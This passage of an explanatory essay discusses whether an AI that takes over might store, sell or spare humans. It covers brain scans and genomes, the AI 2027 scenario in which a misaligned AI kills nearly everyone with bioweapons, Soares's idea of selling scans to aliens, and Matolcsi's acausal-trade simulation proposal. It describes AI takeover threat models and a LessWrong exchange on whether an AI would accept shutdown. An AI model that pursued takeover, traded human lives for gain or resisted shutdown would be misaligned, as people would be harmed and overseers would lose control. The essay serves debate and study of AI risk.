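| Running uploads | No | Yes, if the scans were detailed enough | Disputed |
| Preserved brains | Only if someone repairs the brain itself | Possibly, after revival | Only after revival |
| Stored brain scans | No | Possibly, once someone runs them | Disputed even then |
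| Genomes | No | No | Yes, once someone grows new people |
| Written and digital records | No | In a similar person at best | No |

In a LessWrong exchange about AIs facing shutdown, one participant would happily use a teleporter that destroys people and rebuilds them elsewhere. They thought a model trained on their data could be them, and doubted only that their public records contained enough information. But copies pose a problem for the view that having your memories and character is enough to be you. If an AI ran two copies of your scan, both would remember being you, yet they would lead separate lives. One response is that having someone carry on your memories and plans is what matters, even if that person isn't strictly you.

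In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates the chance of extinction excluding any humans that an AI later simulates without a real causal link to people now alive. By that standard, people grown from stored genomes might count as a continuation of humanity, but people an AI had made up would not.

### Storage without revival

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, has an ending in which the United States and China race to build more capable AIs, and each country's leading AI is misaligned. The two AIs have somewhat different goals but would rather not fight, so they design a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose values are a compromise between theirs. Having two AIs doesn't help people, because neither bargains on their behalf.

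In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that humans are too much of an obstacle to its factories. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

The scenario ends with the scans and genomes stored in a memory bank and nobody revived. Consensus-1 has engineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like offices, where they read about its achievements and approve of them, and this satisfies some of the drives it inherited. So even its liking for human approval gives it no reason to revive actual humans.

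This story isn't evidence of what a real AI would do, but it shows that storing people doesn't guarantee they will be revived. Consensus-1 has the scans, and it probably has the technology and certainly has the resources to run them, but it has no reason to do so.

The LessWrong exchange about shutdown included a more general doubt about relying on some later agent. One participant suggested that an AI might accept being switched off if it thought there was perhaps a 5% chance that developers would reuse their methods and build another AI with similar values. The participant who was happy to use a teleporter replied that accepting death on such a small chance is extremely risky unless something reliably gives future agents your values, and compared it to counting on someone to rebuild you from public records.

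People killed in a takeover would be in a worse position than that AI, since no developer would be left to repeat the methods that produced human values. Keeping records could still be worthwhile as a last resort because it takes few resources, but it is a poor substitute for staying alive. Revival might also be unwelcome. The participant who proposed the 5% was afraid to use a genome sequencing kit they had already paid for, and sometimes regretted writing so much in public, because whoever rebuilt them might treat them badly.

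### Buyers from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people might still store them to sell. Soares has suggested that an AI could save brain scans in case it later meets aliens who would pay for them, and that friendly aliens might then give the people a small part of their own territory to live in. This extends the argument from numbers beyond Earth, since each civilisation the AI might meet is another that might care about people.

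An AI that kept people to sell to aliens could have a long wait. *AI 2027* supposes that there are probably no aliens within about fifty million light years of our galaxy. If two civilisations at that distance expanded towards each other at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 25 million years. An AI could recopy its scans for that long with little effort, whereas living people would need air, food and space the whole time. The prospect of a sale is therefore a better reason to store people than to shield them. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that aliens might pay more for living people if they thought survival required the same body, but the AI would have to guess this before it killed everyone.

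The reader of the Redwood Research notes who doubted that AIs would care about people gave a 5 to 10% chance that trade with aliens, now or later, would motivate an AI to spare humans. In this reader's view, besides being kind, the aliens would have to mind the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

An AI could also sell the same scan to many buyers, which it couldn't do with a living person. The more buyers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is kind and gives a copy of you a good life, but also that at least one is cruel and gives another copy a terrible one. Soares thinks that if anyone does run copies of people after a takeover, the result will probably be strange, because few of the bidders would be friendly to humanity. His best guess is still that people should expect oblivion.

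### Ten planets for sparing humanity

Outsiders might also influence an AI that never meets them. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines that humanity, or a species like it, builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. He proposes that this species then run many realistic simulations of civilisations about to build advanced AI, and watch what each simulated AI does after taking over.

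An AI passes the test if it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes smart enough to tell whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves to an AI that passes and give it ten planets in the real universe, while an AI that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

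An AI that took over the real Earth couldn't be sure that it wasn't taking this test. Let $q$ be its estimate of the chance that it is, $R$ the reward for sparing people, and $c$ what it would lose by sparing them if its world is real. An AI that values every planet equally does better by sparing people if

$$qR > (1-q)c$$

If the reward is ten planets and the loss is one, $q$ only has to be above one in eleven, or about 9%.

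Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving humans alone, but would reduce the reward for each person it killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if some humans survived in freedom, or if it killed everyone's bodies but ran the people as uploads, as long as his advisers were satisfied that the uploads had experiences like those of living people. He would add another ten if the AI improved the Earth in ways that he approved of and that its inhabitants didn't really mind. He doesn't expect to run the simulations himself, but he thinks an AI could predict roughly what people like him would reward.

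The loss would probably be more than one planet, because sparing people would also delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay would put three galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for rival aliens, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. He thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families that a ten-millionth of humanity's resources could go to such payments. An AI that received all of that would get ten times what it stood to lose, so $q$ would again have to be above 9%.

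Matolcsi regards this as essentially acausal trade, which is a deal between parties that can't communicate. Each predicts what the other would do and acts on the prediction. People in worlds where alignment succeeds give up some planets so that AIs in worlds where it fails will spare the people there. An indifferent AI that accepted this reasoning would protect people as a means to its own ends. But the same reasoning would apply to every AI, so ten AIs might all accept it or all dismiss it.

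### Whether the survivors could and would pay

Soares doubted that there would be enough survivors to pay. He and Matolcsi discussed this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches and every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some of them. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving may only be unsure whether the outcome is already settled, and needn't believe that humanity survives in 20% of branches. If survival required 75 quantum events to go the right way, each with a 50% chance, humanity would survive in only one branch in $2^{75}$, or about 38 billion trillion. Soares calculated that the survivors would then struggle to buy a single star for the people in other branches, even if they gave up everything they had.

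Matolcsi replied that the survivors could come from a civilisation whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, if it was similar enough to make the same kind of promise. He also thought such extreme odds were hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. An illness or a scandal can change how much one researcher achieves in a year, so if that work matters at all, chance must affect the outcome by far more than one part in $2^{75}$. Soares answered that it made sense to work on safety without knowing which way the outcome was settled. He agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, but added that survivors from branches that split off earlier would have many more doomed populations to care about.

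Given Matolcsi's reply, odds as bad as one in $2^{75}$ are unlikely, but much better odds could still be a problem. If humanity survived in one branch in a billion, the survivors would have to offer about a billion times what the AI would lose. To make up for a year's delay, they would have to give up a fifth of everything they owned if Ord's figure for the loss is right, and ten times what they owned if the loss is at Matolcsi's upper limit.

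Soares also argued that the survivors wouldn't know which AI to reward, because they would have trouble working out whether the AI that had killed the people in some other branch wanted, say, paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi pointed out that in a simulation they could watch the AI and reward it with whatever it wanted. If they simulated different AIs about as often as people really create them, each AI could expect its values to receive a fair share of the rewards.

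After Matolcsi offered him a bet and the two talked privately, Soares conceded that his argument about identifying the real AIs was wrong. He still thought the plan amounted to selling people to aliens, since the buyers could introduce themselves and pay the AI directly, without any disguise. Another reader thought Soares had conceded too much.

Even survivors with enough resources to make the trade might prefer to keep them for themselves. Soares guessed that people would get more than twice as much enjoyment from one large universe as from two small ones, so the trade wouldn't be worth making. Matolcsi answered that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save another Earth, and that even a small group of them could provide enough. He found it odd that people who warn parents that AI will probably kill their children would refuse to give up a billionth of the future's resources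 to prevent it.

A commenter doubted that anyone alive today could bind their future self to such a promise. A child might vow to spend all their money on comic books and action figures if they ever became rich, but would ignore the vow as an adult. Matolcsi thought the adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money that way. Another commenter said that an AI unsure about the promise would give it a 50% chance of being kept and still accept the deal. Halving the expected reward from ten planets to five raises the lowest acceptable $q$ from 9% to about 17%.

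One critic said that an AI that took over could later run its own simulations of many young AIs like itself and reward those that ignored people, so the promised planets would no longer be an incentive to spare humans. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to outbid humans, some of whom would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth. Soares thought that running large numbers of simulations achieved nothing, because an AI that adds up planets across all possible worlds would value a million simulations that give it ten planets each exactly as much as one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi agreed, but thought the first AI to take over might not reason that way, in which case the number of simulations could help persuade it.

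Matolcsi thinks his argument is a strong case against putting the probability that AI would kill literally everyone above 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares are unmoved by such scenarios. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare them to the chance that someone who drinks poison reaches a brilliant doctor and survives, paralysed from the neck down. The comparison gives a good reason not to drink the poison, but it doesn't show how likely the doctor is to succeed.

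Matolcsi lists several ways his plan could fail. An AI might dismiss the idea of simulators it had never seen, or want something so cruel that no decent civilisation would provide it. Even an AI that accepted the whole argument might kill billions of people while taking over. It would forfeit part of its ten planets, but a better chance of beating its rivals to the real universe would matter far more to it. He thinks it wouldn't attack Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that his argument wouldn't stop it from attacking the United States with nuclear weapons if that helped it take over the world.
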